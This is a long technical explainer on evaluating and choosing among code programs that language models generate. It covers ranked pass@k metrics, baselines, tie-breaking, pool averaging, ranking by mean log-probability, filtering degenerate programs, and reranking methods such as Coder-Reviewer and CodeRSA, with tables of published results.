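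How much the candidates in a pool disagree may matter too. *Pragmatic Reasoning improves LLM Code Generation* (2025) gave every selector the same ten candidates per problem and grouped the problems by how often the candidates' test results differed. The paper's own selector seemed more useful on problems where the results differed more often, though the paper calls this pattern only suggestive.

### Baselines for a selector

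Comparing the selector with random choice from the same pool shows whether its ranking contains any useful information. It doesn't show whether generating the pool was worthwhile, because the pool may have been sampled at a temperature that suits many attempts better than one.

Two baselines are better for that question. One is greedy decoding, which produces one program and needs no tuning. The other is a single random sample at the best temperature for k = 1. The evaluator should find that temperature on separate validation tasks.

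Inala and colleagues ran Codex and CodeRanker at two temperatures, with 100 candidates per task. The last two columns follow from their scores:

| Benchmark and temperature | Random choice | Ranked pass@1 | Oracle | Selection gap | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, 0.8 | 26.3% | 32.3% | 88.4% | 56.1 points | 10% |
| HumanEval, 0.2 | 35.2% | 42.7% | 69.5% | 26.8 points | 22% |
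| MBPP, 0.8 | 36.4% | 41.8% | 84.8% | 43.0 points | 11% |
| MBPP, 0.2 | 47.2% | 46.8% | 70.0% | 23.2 points | −2% |

At a temperature of 0.8, the ranker appears to add about 6 points on HumanEval and 5 on MBPP. But one unranked program at 0.2 does better than the ranked choice at 0.8, scoring 35.2% against 32.3% on HumanEval and 47.2% against 41.8% on MBPP. A user would have been better off with one program generated at the lower temperature than with the ranker's choice from 100 at the higher one.

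It is fairer to compare the best ranked score with the best unranked score. On HumanEval these are 42.7% and 35.2%, so ranking helps, but on MBPP it gains nothing. The selection gap also halves on both benchmarks when the temperature falls, but much of that drop occurs because there are fewer correct programs for the oracle to select. A small gap can therefore result from a poor pool of programs as well as from a good selector.

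A high sampling temperature can make a selector look better than it is, because it adds programs that are easy to reject. On MBPP at temperature 0.8, CodeRanker raised the share of chosen programs that ran without an error from 74.8% to 93.2%, but the share that were correct rose only from 36.4% to 41.8%. So the ranker avoided most of the crashes but often chose a program that ran and gave a wrong answer. Sampling at a lower temperature would probably avoid some of those crashes without any ranking.

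Papers use different baselines. Chen, Zhang and colleagues compare CodeT with greedy decoding for one program, and with random draws at temperature 0.8 for 10 and 100 programs. With the Codex model code-davinci-002 on HumanEval, CodeT's first choice scored 65.8%, against 47.0% for greedy decoding. That comparison helps someone decide whether to deploy CodeT, but calculating the share recovered also requires the score of one random candidate at temperature 0.8, which the comparison doesn't include.

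Comparing a selection method with random choice can also expose errors. Li and colleagues report that a small AlphaCode model solved 17.67% of the introductory APPS problems with five random programs, but 14.36% with five chosen from 1,000 after discarding those that failed the example tests. A filter that discards only wrong programs can't lower the expected score, so either this filter also discarded correct programs or the two figures differ in some other respect. A script extracted the example tests from the problem descriptions, so faulty tests are one possible cause.

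### Ties

Inala and colleagues' definition assumes that every candidate has a different score, but many selectors produce ties. A filter based on visible tests gives only two scores, pass and fail, so it may leave thousands of candidates tied.

*DOCE* (2024), a study of methods that choose programs by running them, breaks ties by taking the candidate that comes first in the list. This is harmless if the programs are listed in the order they were randomly generated, but if the list is sorted in a way that reflects correctness, for example with passing programs first, the tie-break uses information about which programs are correct.

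It is safer to average over all ways of breaking the tie, which requires no simulation. Suppose no candidate above the tied group is correct, the group has m candidates of which c are correct, and t places remain in the top k. The chance of success is then the pass@k estimate for the tied group, with m as the pool size and t as the number drawn. If the selector gives every candidate the same score, the result equals pass@k, as it should for a selector that provides no information.

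### Averaging over pools

A single pool gives each task a score of 0 or 1, so the result is noisy. An evaluator can reduce the noise by generating more candidates than the system would use, drawing many pools of size n from them, running the selector on each pool and averaging the results. Jain and colleagues generated 125 candidates per task and drew 50 pools of 25.

They call this bootstrapping, which normally means drawing with replacement. If they drew that way, a pool of 25 would contain only about 23 different candidates on average. Repeated candidates slightly lower the oracle's score and can cause a selector that relies on agreement between programs to choose wrongly. Drawing without replacement avoids both problems.

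Li and colleagues draw without replacement. When AlphaCode filters by example tests and then submits at random, their procedure doesn't even need the programs, only counts. For each problem, let K be the number of programs generated, e the number that pass the example tests and s the number that pass all tests. With AlphaCode's letters, the evaluator repeats these steps many times and averages:

1. Draw k of the K programs at random and note how many pass the example tests.
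2. Submit n of those, or all of them if there are fewer than n.
3. Draw that many programs at random from the e that pass the example tests, and count the problem as solved if any of them is among the s correct ones.

A selector that compares candidates with one another, such as a clustering method, has to run again on every pool because its order can change. A selector that scores each candidate separately keeps the same order, and for k = 1 there is an exact formula. If y_i is 1 when the candidate in place i of a ranked list of N is correct, the expected score for pools of n is

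$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,\binom{N-i}{n-1}\Big/\binom{N}{n}$$

The candidate in place i comes first in a smaller pool if the draw includes it and takes the other n − 1 candidates from the N − i below it. Applied to the four tasks above, with N = 5, the formula gives:

| Pool size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selector's first choice | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.325 | 0.300 | 0.250 |
| Oracle | 0.300 | 0.450 | 0.550 | 0.650 | 0.750 |

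The oracle always benefits from more candidates, but this selector does best with three. On B and C it ranks at least one wrong program above the correct one, and a larger pool is more likely to include such a program. An evaluator should therefore test a selector at the pool size the real system will use.

The baseline and the selector should also use the same pool of programs, with or without duplicates, because removing duplicates changes the score of random choice. In Chen, Zhang and colleagues' tests with a smaller Codex model on HumanEval, removing duplicate programs raised the score for one program from 44.5% to 46.9%, while removing duplicate tests instead lowered it to 42.2%. Each change amounts to about four of the 164 tasks.

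### Uncertainty across tasks

The choice of tasks adds uncertainty, as it does for pass@k. For an AlphaCode model choosing ten submissions from 100,000 programs, Li and colleagues report a solve rate of 24.1%, with a 95% interval from 23.2% to 25.0%. They calculated the interval by resampling trained models and clustering runs while keeping the 117 validation problems fixed. If those problems are treated as a random sample of contest problems, the choice of problems alone adds an uncertainty of about 8 percentage points either way.

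When comparing a selector with random choice, the evaluator can reduce this uncertainty by using the same tasks and pools for both. The evaluator subtracts the score of random choice from the selector's score on each task, then averages the differences. The standard error of that average is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of tasks. In the four-task example at k = 1, the differences are 0.2, −0.2, −0.2 and 0. Their average is −0.05 with a standard error of 0.10, so the example provides no real evidence that the selector is worse than chance.

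### Several scores called pass@k

Jain and colleagues call ranked pass@k a common metric, but many papers that report it leave out the word "ranked". Even Inala and colleagues, who defined the term, write in their introduction that they improved Codex's pass@1 on HumanEval from 26% to 32%. The 26% is for one random program, and the 32% is for the top-ranked program of 100.

Lyu and colleagues report both kinds of score under the same headings. On CodeContests, AlphaCode's benchmark of contest problems, they list a pass@1 of 2.9% for ChatGPT alone and 7.3% for ChatGPT with their ranker, which chooses from 200 candidates. This fits their definition, in which pass@k describes the k programs that a user tests, in whatever order the system presents them. But a reader who knows only the usual definition could mistake 7.3% for the success rate of a single attempt.

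Ordinary pass@k can also be described as if it involved ranking. In *Contextualized Code Pretraining for Code Generation*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) sample programs at random and use the standard estimator, so their score is ordinary pass@k, but they define it by whether at least one of the "top-K outputs" passes. *Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation* (2026) states its measure more clearly, as "Pass@1 after reranking", which it aims to maximise, but it uses k for the number of candidates generated.

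| Source | Printed name | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Inala and colleagues | ranked pass@k | any of the top k from 100 |
| Li and colleagues | n@k | any of n submissions chosen from k |
| Chen, Zhang and colleagues | pass@k | for CodeT on HumanEval and MBPP, any of k chosen from 100 |
| Lyu and colleagues | Pass@k | with a ranker, any of the top k from 200; without one, any of k random programs |
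| Liu and colleagues | Pass@K | any of K random programs |

Even two scores of the same kind can be hard to compare. Chen, Zhang and colleagues compare CodeT's 65.8% on HumanEval with the previous best of 42.7%, from CodeRanker, where both systems choose one program from 100. But the model behind CodeT scored 47.0% with greedy decoding, before any selection, and CodeT runs the programs while CodeRanker ranks them without running them. The 23-point difference therefore reflects both a stronger model and a selector with more information.

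## How to rank programs by mean log-probability

A language model computes a probability for every token it writes, and a system can use those numbers to rank a pool of candidates without running any of them. Chen and colleagues tried this with Codex in 2021, and later papers on choosing among programs often use it as a baseline. The procedure is:

1. For each candidate, record the log of the probability that the model gave each token.
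2. Add up the logs.
3. Divide the sum by the number of tokens.
4. Sort the candidates by the result, highest first.

For a program of T tokens, the score is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

where x is the prompt, y_t is the token in place t, and y_{<t} stands for the tokens before it. The log of a probability is never above zero, so the best possible score is 0.

Suppose one candidate has four tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9. Their natural logs sum to −1.13, with a mean of −0.28. A second candidate has eight tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, so its logs sum to −1.79, with a mean of −0.22. The second candidate ranks higher by the mean, even though its sum is lower. Every extra token lowers the sum, and dividing by the length is meant to offset this.

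Some papers rank by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of minus the mean log-probability. Choosing the lowest perplexity is the same as choosing the highest mean log-probability, as Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) point out in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*.

### What to fix before comparing scores

The mean covers only the tokens of the generated program, because the prompt's tokens are the same for every candidate. Chen and colleagues stopped Codex when it began something new, such as another function or a print statement, so an evaluator copying their setup has to decide whether to count the stopping tokens as part of the program. An empty program has no other tokens, so excluding these leaves it without a score.

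Some systems also leave predictable syntax out of the average. *TableMind++* (2026), an agent that writes code to answer questions about tables, excludes keywords and assignment operators because their probabilities are close to 1, which raises the average and can hide a low-probability variable name or number. The agent uses the resulting score to decide when to rewrite its code, not to choose among candidates.

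**The temperature used for scoring.** A system can take the probabilities at temperature 1, as the model originally computes them, or at the temperature it used for sampling. The choice can change the ranking. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.65 to one first token and 0.35 to another. Candidate A starts with the more probable one, after which the model is unsure and A takes the best of three options with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Candidate B starts with the less probable one, after which its second token is certain. Their mean log-probabilities are:

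| Temperature used for scoring | Candidate A | Candidate B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.67 | −0.52 | B |
| 0.8 | −0.63 | −0.58 | B |
| 0.2 | −0.22 | −1.57 | A |

Scoring candidates at temperature 1 is a sensible default because the score then doesn't depend on how the system sampled them. This matters most when a pool mixes temperatures. *Rethinking Neural Decompilation* (Mächtle, Sriram and colleagues, 2026) drew each pool at six temperatures from 0 to 1. Scoring each candidate at its own sampling temperature would favour those drawn at low temperatures, whatever their quality.

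Nucleus sampling raises the same issue. At each step, it keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a set share of the total probability (95% in the Codex experiments), and rescales their probabilities. Scores computed after rescaling are slightly higher than scores computed before it.

**Duplicates.** Exact copies have the same score, so removing them can't change which program comes first. Removing them can change the top k when k is more than 1, because three copies of the top program would otherwise fill the first three places. Copies are common near the top of the list because the model samples its most probable programs most often.

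### Why probable programs might be correct

*AlignCoder* (2026), which presents a system for completing code within large projects, suggests that well-formed code tends to have a higher mean log-probability because it resembles the model's training data, and because valid syntax and coherent logic make each next token easier to predict. It lists exceptions, including unusual but correct styles, specialised subjects and gaps in what the model has learned.

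*Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) describes a weakness in this explanation. The model assigns probabilities to tokens one by one, but correctness depends on what the finished program does. In the paper's example, a program that compares every pair of elements in a list passes its tests, while one that compares only neighbouring elements fails. Their average token probabilities are similar because both look like ordinary code and the mistake takes up little of the text.

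The method's main advantage is that it adds little work. The probabilities are a by-product of generation, so ranking takes only a few additions and a division per candidate. It needs no tests, no safe environment for running unknown code and no second model. The system still has to generate the pool, but this can be quick with a small model. Mächtle and colleagues needed 0.126 seconds per candidate on average, or 12.6 seconds for a pool of 100.

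### The Codex experiment

The best-known result comes from Codex-S, a version of Codex that Chen and colleagues trained further on correct standalone functions. They collected 10,000 problems from programming-contest and interview websites and about 40,000 functions from open-source projects with automated tests. To remove ambiguous or very hard problems, they had Codex write 100 programs for each problem and dropped those for which no program passed.

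Their headline figures for Codex-S on HumanEval are:

| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| One program | 37.7% |
| Highest mean log-probability of 100 | 44.5% |
| Oracle choosing from 100 | 77.5% |

The share of the gap that ranking recovers should be measured from random choice on the same pool of samples. Measured from 37.7%, ranking gains 6.8 points out of a possible 39.8, or 17%, but the 37.7% probably comes from somewhere else. The caption with these figures gives a temperature of 0.8 for all samples, while the paper's results section gives a temperature of 0, which means greedy decoding, for Codex-S's pass@1. A third passage, comparing Codex-S with another model, gives Codex-S's pass@1 at a temperature of 0.8 as 32.2%.

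With 32.2% as the baseline, ranking gains 12.3 points of the 45.3-point gap, or 27%. This baseline also fits better with another of the paper's results. Averaged over pools of 1 to 100 candidates, ranking by mean log-probability beat random choice by 11.6 points for Codex-S, over 2 points more than for the original Codex. If the gain with 100 candidates were only 6.8 points, ranking would have to work much better on smaller pools to produce that average.

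The caption therefore seems to be wrong about the 37.7%, but a single greedy run wouldn't give exactly that figure either. Solving 62 of the 164 tasks would give 37.8%, and solving 61 would give 37.2%, so the published number may be an average of several slightly different runs.

The 6.8 points are still useful as the gain over greedy decoding. That gain is about 11 more tasks solved out of 164, and it requires generating 100 programs per task instead of one.

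Chen and colleagues conclude that heuristic ranking can pick out accurate programs when testing every candidate is impractical. This holds for many tasks, but on about a third of HumanEval problems the ranking put a wrong program first even though the pool contained a correct one. Dividing the summed log-probability by length was also essential, since ranking by the sum alone could do slightly worse than choosing at random.

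They also tried ranking by back-translation, which scores a program by how well it predicts its own description. For this they used Codex-D, a model that writes a description from code, which they had trained for safety reasons, as a way to describe the intent behind generated programs. The score of a candidate is the probability that Codex-D gives to the task's original description after reading the candidate:

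$$P(\text{original description}\mid\text{candidate})$$

A program that ignores part of the task should make the full description less probable. In the experiment, back-translation beat random choice but did worse than mean log-probability, and Chen and colleagues write that the method "appears to overfit quickly". Codex-D wasn't very reliable for scoring programs. When they graded ten of its descriptions for each HumanEval task by hand, 20.3% were correct. Back-translation also takes more compute than mean log-probability, because a second model has to process every candidate.

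### Later tests on code

Jain and colleagues compared mean log-probability with random choice from pools of 25, using three Codex models and two Llama models:

| Model | HumanEval, random | HumanEval, ranked | MBPP, random | MBPP, ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex-davinci-002 | 43.5% | 53.9% | 53.6% | 51.2% |
| Codex-davinci-001 | 34.5% | 40.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Codex-Cushman | 31.1% | 35.5% | 30.5% | 31.9% |
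| Llama-30B | 20.7% | 22.8% | 26.2% | 27.3% |
| Llama-13B | 14.2% | 17.0% | 18.5% | 19.7% |

Ranking helped in nine of the ten cases, but the gain on MBPP was always under 3 points. Codex-davinci-002 had both the largest gain, 10.4 points on HumanEval, and the only loss, 2.4 points on MBPP. So a model that gains from ranking on one benchmark may not gain on another.

Mächtle and colleagues supply the oracle's score as well, in a 2026 study of decompilation, the task of recovering source code from a compiled program. Their models received either raw assembly code or a rough reconstruction from Ghidra, a conventional decompiler, and wrote 100 candidates in C. One benchmark is a C version of HumanEval, and the other, ExeBench, consists of real functions from GitHub. The last column follows from their scores:

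| Benchmark and input | Random choice | Lowest perplexity | Oracle | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Ghidra | 68.2% | 73.3% | 92.7% | 21% |
| HumanEval, assembly | 47.0% | 55.0% | 80.4% | 24% |
| ExeBench, Ghidra | 69.5% | 70.4% | 86.8% | 5% |
| ExeBench, assembly | 59.4% | 65.1% | 75.7% | 35% |

These scores exclude inputs for which no candidate compiled, which removed more than half of the ExeBench assembly inputs. In three of the four settings, perplexity was the best selector among those that don't run the code. Its gain of 0.9 points in the third row is within the noise. Mächtle and colleagues suggest that real projects contain helper functions unlike anything in the model's training data, and that this makes the probabilities less informative. That can't be the whole explanation, because the highest share in the table comes from the same benchmark with a different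 model and input.

Codex-S falls within this range at 27%. Ranking programs using only the model's own probabilities has recovered roughly a quarter of the gap in several settings and almost none in another.

Rathnasuriya and Yang's results from October 2026 look worse. They tested four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on versions of HumanEval and MBPP with stronger tests. If one passing and one failing program are drawn at random, the passing one has the lower perplexity 52% to 67% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. None of the 17 scores they computed from generated programs exceeded 70%.

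On BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 tasks that make heavy use of software libraries, the relationship reversed for two of the models. CodeLlama gave its tokens an average probability of 0.956 in failing programs and 0.943 in passing ones. The 10% of its programs with the highest averages all failed.

But these comparisons use one program per task, whereas a selector compares candidates for the same task. A task's vocabulary may be common in the training data even if the model can't solve the task. That would raise the probability of every candidate and leave their order unchanged. The results are therefore strong evidence against using a fixed probability threshold to decide which programs to trust, but weaker evidence about ranking candidates for the same task.

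### Other confidence scores

Mean log-probability uses only the probability of the token that was drawn. Kang and colleagues proposed self-certainty, which uses the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each step. With V tokens in the vocabulary, it is

$$-\frac{1}{TV}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log\big(V\,p(j\mid x,\,y_{<t})\big)$$

Self-certainty is zero if the model assigns every token the same probability at every step, and it rises as the model concentrates its probability on fewer tokens. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.9, but sampling draws another with a probability of 0.02. The draw sharply lowers the mean log-probability but doesn't affect self-certainty at that position, though it may affect it at later ones. Because the inner sum gives every vocabulary entry the same weight, self-certainty depends largely on how little probability the model assigns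 to the thousands of tokens that would make no sense at a given position.

Kang and colleagues tested self-certainty on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems, with a general model of 8 billion parameters and a coding model of 32 billion. For both models, choosing the candidate with the highest self-certainty beat greedy decoding, and the advantage grew with the number of candidates. They report an oracle score only for the smaller model, and self-certainty scored far below it.

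The comparison of self-certainty with perplexity covered only mathematics. There, self-certainty kept improving up to 64 samples, while the other measures levelled off or declined after 16. The code experiment doesn't settle whether self-certainty selects programs better than mean log-probability does.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested four confidence scores, including self-certainty and mean log-probability, as training rewards in place of test results. Rewarding mean log-probability brought a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 15.1% on LiveCodeBench after 50 steps, close to the 15.4% that training on test results reached after 100. With further training, all four scores stopped helping or did harm.

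The training made the models more confident in both correct and incorrect programs, so the scores separated the two less well than after training on test results. A model trained this way is likely to rank its own candidate programs poorly. The models' responses also shrank from about 7,300 tokens to about 1,000 or fewer.

### Which models provide log-probabilities

Anyone who runs an open model can record its log-probabilities. They can also feed a finished program back in and score it at temperature 1, whatever settings produced it. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, logged the 20 highest log-probabilities at every position on a single consumer graphics card with vLLM, a widely used program for running such models.

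Access to log-probabilities is patchier for commercial models, and much of the practical information comes from users. On OpenAI's developer forum, a post in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* gives a working request for the 20 most probable tokens at each position from GPT-4.1 nano, which doesn't reason before answering. For the GPT-5 series, a post in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". A reply in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* dates this restriction to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

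As a partial exception, the user who started *GPT-5.1/5.2* could get log-probabilities from those two models by switching reasoning off, but the returned list was empty when the request also required output in a fixed data format.

In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin reported that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected a request for log-probabilities. Someone replied that Gemini didn't yet support them through its OpenAI-compatible interface. Newer models have replaced those discussed in all these posts, so a developer should send a test request to the current model before designing a selector around the score.

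Mean log-probability needs only the log-probability of each token the model wrote. Some other confidence scores can be computed from a list of 20 alternatives for each token, but self-certainty needs the probabilities of the whole vocabulary.

### What reasoning tokens do to the score

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before the program, and some services hide that reasoning. The ideal score would be the program's probability given only the task, but computing it would mean adding up the probability of reaching the program through every possible chain of reasoning. That is impractical, so a system has to use one of two substitutes.

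The mean log-probability can be taken over everything the model wrote, including the reasoning, but then the program hardly affects the result. In a response of 7,300 tokens, the length at the start of Jin and colleagues' training runs, a program of 300 tokens makes up 4% of the tokens. If the program's own mean log-probability fell from −0.1 to −0.6, the overall score would fall by only 0.02.

The score can also average over the program's tokens alone, given the reasoning. The reasoning has usually fixed an approach by then, so the program's tokens may have high probability even if the approach is wrong. Much of the model's uncertainty about the task will have appeared earlier, in tokens that this score leaves out. If the service hides the reasoning but returns log-probabilities for the visible answer, this is the only version available.

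Results from mathematics suggest that the reasoning isn't a reliable guide either. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) introduced a method that discards a chain of reasoning if the model's confidence, averaged over a moving window of tokens, ever drops too low. Mallappa tested this confidence score on 500 problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. On competition problems, the score ranked a correct chain above an incorrect one for the same problem 58.5% of the time, while preferring the shorter chain did so 71.5% of the time. After Mallappa removed the effect of length, the confidence score fell to 48.6%, no better than guessing.

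## How ranking by likelihood goes wrong

Suppose the pool for a task contains three programs. A is a single return statement, B is a correct solution, and C prints one line after another in a repeating pattern. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every token in a program have the same probability:

| Program | Tokens | Probability of each token | Sum of logs | Mean of logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, trivial | 4 | 0.50 | −2.77 | −0.69 |
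| B, correct | 20 | 0.80 | −4.46 | −0.22 |
| C, repetitive | 100 | 0.97 | −3.05 | −0.03 |

Ranking by the sum puts A first and ranking by the mean puts C first, so neither delivers the correct program.

The sum favours A because it is short. Dividing by length removes that advantage but favours repetitive programs. After a model has written a few nearly identical lines, the next one is easy to predict, so each repetition adds tokens with probabilities close to 1 and raises the average. If the first 10 tokens of a program each have a probability of 0.5 and all later ones 0.99, the mean log-probability rises from −0.69 after 10 tokens to −0.08 after 100.

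Some systems compromise by dividing the sum by a power of the length. No such compromise would choose B here, because C has a higher sum than B and is also longer, so adjusting for length favors C even more.

### Degenerate programs and larger pools

In *Coder Reviewer Reranking for Code Generation*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022) tested these biases with Codex-davinci-002 on MBPP-sanitized, a cleaned-up set of 427 MBPP tasks. They added three useless programs to the pool for each task: a lone return statement, 50 separate statements printing the numbers from 1 to 50, and a comment repeating the task description. The sum favoured the return statement and the mean favoured the print statements. The copied comment did well on a different score, described below.

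Models also write such degenerate programs without anyone planting them, and a larger pool is more likely to contain one. Suppose 1% of samples are degenerate and any degenerate program ranks above all the others. A pool of 10 will contain at least one about 10% of the time, and a pool of 100 about 63% of the time. These figures come from the pass@k formula, with p as the chance that a sample is degenerate instead of correct. If the selector would otherwise be right on 60% of tasks, its score is 54% with 10 candidates and 22% with 100.

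The real declines were milder. On MBPP-sanitized, Zhang and colleagues found that ranking by either the sum or the mean became less accurate as the pool grew towards 50 candidates. Jain and colleagues increased the pool on MBPP from 5 to 100, and the mean soon did worse than random choice. They think degenerate programs are the likely cause. In the original Codex experiment, however, the mean still comfortably beat random choice with 100 candidates.

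### Filtering out degenerate programs

The simplest remedy is to remove these programs before ranking. Zhang and colleagues did the following:

1. They discarded empty programs and, for Python functions, those containing only `return` or `pass`.
2. They discarded programs that the compression tool zlib could shrink to less than a quarter of their original size, because repetitive text compresses well.
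3. They removed comments from Python programs and blanked out printed messages, so that a program couldn't score well by quoting the task.

The second step takes only a few lines:

```python
import zlib

def is_repetitive(program):
    data = program.encode()
    return len(data) > 4 * len(zlib.compress(data))
```

For Codex-davinci-002, choosing from 25 candidates, the filter changed the scores as follows:

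| Selector | HumanEval, unfiltered | HumanEval, filtered | MBPP-sanitized, unfiltered | MBPP-sanitized, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 48.0% | 49.2% | 58.1% | 58.8% |
| Highest sum | 38.1% | 45.1% | 55.3% | 59.8% |
| Highest mean | 59.7% | 60.2% | 60.0% | 60.5% |

The filter helped the sum most, but on HumanEval the sum still did worse than random choice, so it favours programs that are too short even when they aren't trivial. The mean gained half a point on each benchmark. On HumanEval that is less than one task, so repetitive programs can't have hurt the mean much there. Zhang and colleagues found the filter more important for the mean on NL2Bash, a set of shell-command tasks, where the models' output was more repetitive.

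All the scores in the table were computed after removing programs that crashed when run. A system that can't run code can't remove these programs, so it should score lower. With the degenerate programs removed but the crashing ones left in, the HumanEval scores are 44.0% for random choice, 38.7% for the sum and 56.5% for the mean.

Degenerate programs may also explain why the mean did worse than random choice for Codex-davinci-002 on MBPP in Jain and colleagues' tests (51.2% against 53.6%). This was the only one of their 15 cases, including those on MBPP-sanitized, in which the mean did worse. Zhang and colleagues also ran this model on MBPP with pools of 25, and random choice again scored 53.6%. But they had filtered out the degenerate programs, and their mean scored 55.5%.

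The MBPP figures in Jain and colleagues' paper need some caution, though. Another table gives 41.6% for what appears to be the same score as the 51.2%. The paper also reports the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the position of the first correct program, averaged over tasks. This average can't be lower than the share of tasks with a correct program in first place, because each of those tasks contributes 1 to it. Yet for Codex-Cushman on MBPP, the paper gives a mean reciprocal rank of 0.290 and a share of 0.319.

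A selector gains nothing by favouring long programs, because length by itself is a poor guide to correctness. When Jain and colleagues chose the longest candidate from Codex-davinci-002, its score was within a point of that from random choice on both HumanEval and MBPP.

A preference for short programs may sometimes help. On Spider, a benchmark of SQL database queries, ranking by the sum of token log-probabilities, which favours short queries, beat ranking by the mean for all eight models that Zhang and colleagues tested. It also beat random choice by 4.6 to 9.5 points, perhaps because an unnecessary clause usually makes a query wrong. A developer should therefore try both scores on validation tasks instead of assuming that the mean is better.

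### Checking whether the program explains the task

A filter catches only the kinds of bad program that its designer thought of. Coder-Reviewer, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, adds a second score based on how well the program predicts the task description. The system puts the finished program first in the prompt, asks the same model for a description, and records the probability of the original one. With x for the description and y for the program, the combined score is

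$$\log p(y\mid x)+\log p(x\mid y)$$

In the normalised version, the system divides each term by its own number of tokens.

In the opening example, suppose the description has 15 tokens. After reading B, the model gives each of them a probability of 0.5. After reading A or C, which have little to do with the task, it gives each a probability of 0.2. The combined scores are then:

| Program | Using sums | Using means |
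|---|---|---|
| A, trivial | −26.9 | −2.30 |
| B, correct | −14.9 | −0.92 |
| C, repetitive | −27.2 | −1.64 |

B now comes first either way.

Bayes' rule gives another way to see why this works. It says that

$$\log p(x\mid y)=\log p(y\mid x)+\log p(x)-\log p(y)$$

The description is the same for every candidate, so log p(x) doesn't affect the order. Adding the two scores is then equivalent to ranking by

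$$\log p(y\mid x)-\tfrac{1}{2}\log p(y)$$

The second term is a penalty for programs that are probable whatever the task is, as a bare return statement would be.

This equivalence assumes that the model's probabilities in the two directions are consistent, which isn't guaranteed. Zhang and colleagues also tried the second form, estimating p(y) by deleting the description from the prompt. It scored 55.3% on HumanEval, compared with 56.7% for the first form.

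The gains for Codex-davinci-002, after both kinds of filtering, were:

| Benchmark | Sum | Sum with reviewer | Mean | Mean with reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 45.1% | 56.7% | 60.2% | 62.5% |
| MBPP-sanitized | 59.8% | 64.4% | 60.5% | 61.6% |
| Plotting (155 questions about drawing charts) | 57.7% | 58.3% | 59.4% | 68.0% |
| Spider | 74.1% | 74.5% | 69.9% | 71.0% |

The largest improvement on HumanEval, 11.6 points, is over the sum, which is a poor choice for that benchmark. The best score with the reviewer exceeds the best without it by 2.3, 3.9, 8.6 and 0.4 points. Across all eight models and six benchmarks, the best version with the reviewer scored higher in 43 of 48 cases. The five exceptions all involved CodeGen models, which may be worse at predicting descriptions from code.

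The reviewer score is also flawed because it favours programs that copy the description. The comment planted in the first experiment scored well on it, which is why comments are removed.

Jain and colleagues' selector, which favours candidates that resemble the rest of the pool, is a remedy that takes less computation because it needs no second pass through the model. One version counts the tokens a candidate shares with the others, giving less weight to tokens that had low probability, and multiplies the result by the exponential of the mean log-probability. A bare return statement scores low on overlap because it shares few tokens with longer programs, and a repetitive program gains nothing from its repetitions because each distinct token counts only once. The combined score beat the mean alone in all 15 cases. For Codex-davinci-002 it reached 56.8% on HumanEval and 59.4% on MBPP, about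 the same as normalised Coder-Reviewer in the same tests, and on MBPP it remained effective as the pool grew to 100.

### Wrong programs that look normal

Some wrong programs would pass any filter for degenerate code. *Pragmatic Reasoning improves LLM Code Generation* describes a case from MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests. The task was to find the product of the first even and the first odd number in a list. One of Llama-3-8B's candidates took two inputs named `even` and `odd` and multiplied them. Another searched the list as the task required. Their scores were:

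| Program | Log-probability of the program (sum) | Log-probability of the description | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies two inputs (wrong) | −23.06 | −46.87 | −69.93 |
| Searches the list (correct) | −36.67 | −36.18 | −72.85 |

The reviewer score was 10.7 higher for the correct program, but the program score was 13.6 higher for the wrong one, so Coder-Reviewer selected the wrong one. The wrong program is simpler and would be a reasonable answer to a vaguer version of the task.

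The paper's own method, CodeRSA, tries to find the candidate that fits this task better than it fits similar ones. The model first writes a description of what each candidate does. CodeRSA then compares the candidates in pairs. Let I₀ be the original task and Iⱼ the description of candidate j. Candidate i beats candidate j if the following is positive:

$$\big[\log p(c_i\mid I_0)-\log p(c_i\mid I_j)\big]-\big[\log p(c_j\mid I_0)-\log p(c_j\mid I_i)\big]$$

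Each bracket compares the same code under two descriptions. Anything that makes the code probable under both, such as being short, largely cancels out. A candidate's final score combines the share of these contests it wins with its average log-probability under all the descriptions. In the example, the correct program won all nine of its contests and the wrong one won four.

The paper compares CodeRSA with ranking by the sum and with Coder-Reviewer. Each pool had ten candidates, all of them free of syntax errors, and the scores are averages over five sets of pools. The share of the gap recovered follows from the paper's figures:

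| Benchmark | Model | Sum | Coder-Reviewer | CodeRSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | Llama-3-8B | 18% | 31% | 41% |
| HumanEval+ | Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 8% | 32% |
| HumanEval+ | Qwen2.5-32B-Coder | 13% | 22% | 31% |
| HumanEval+ | Llama-3-70B | 14% | 25% | 39% |
| MBPP+ | Llama-3-8B | 18% | 18% | 27% |
| MBPP+ | Qwen2.5-7B | 24% | 24% | 37% |
| MBPP+ | Qwen2.5-32B-Coder | 16% | −22% | 44% |
| MBPP+ | Llama-3-70B | 10% | 13% | 33% |
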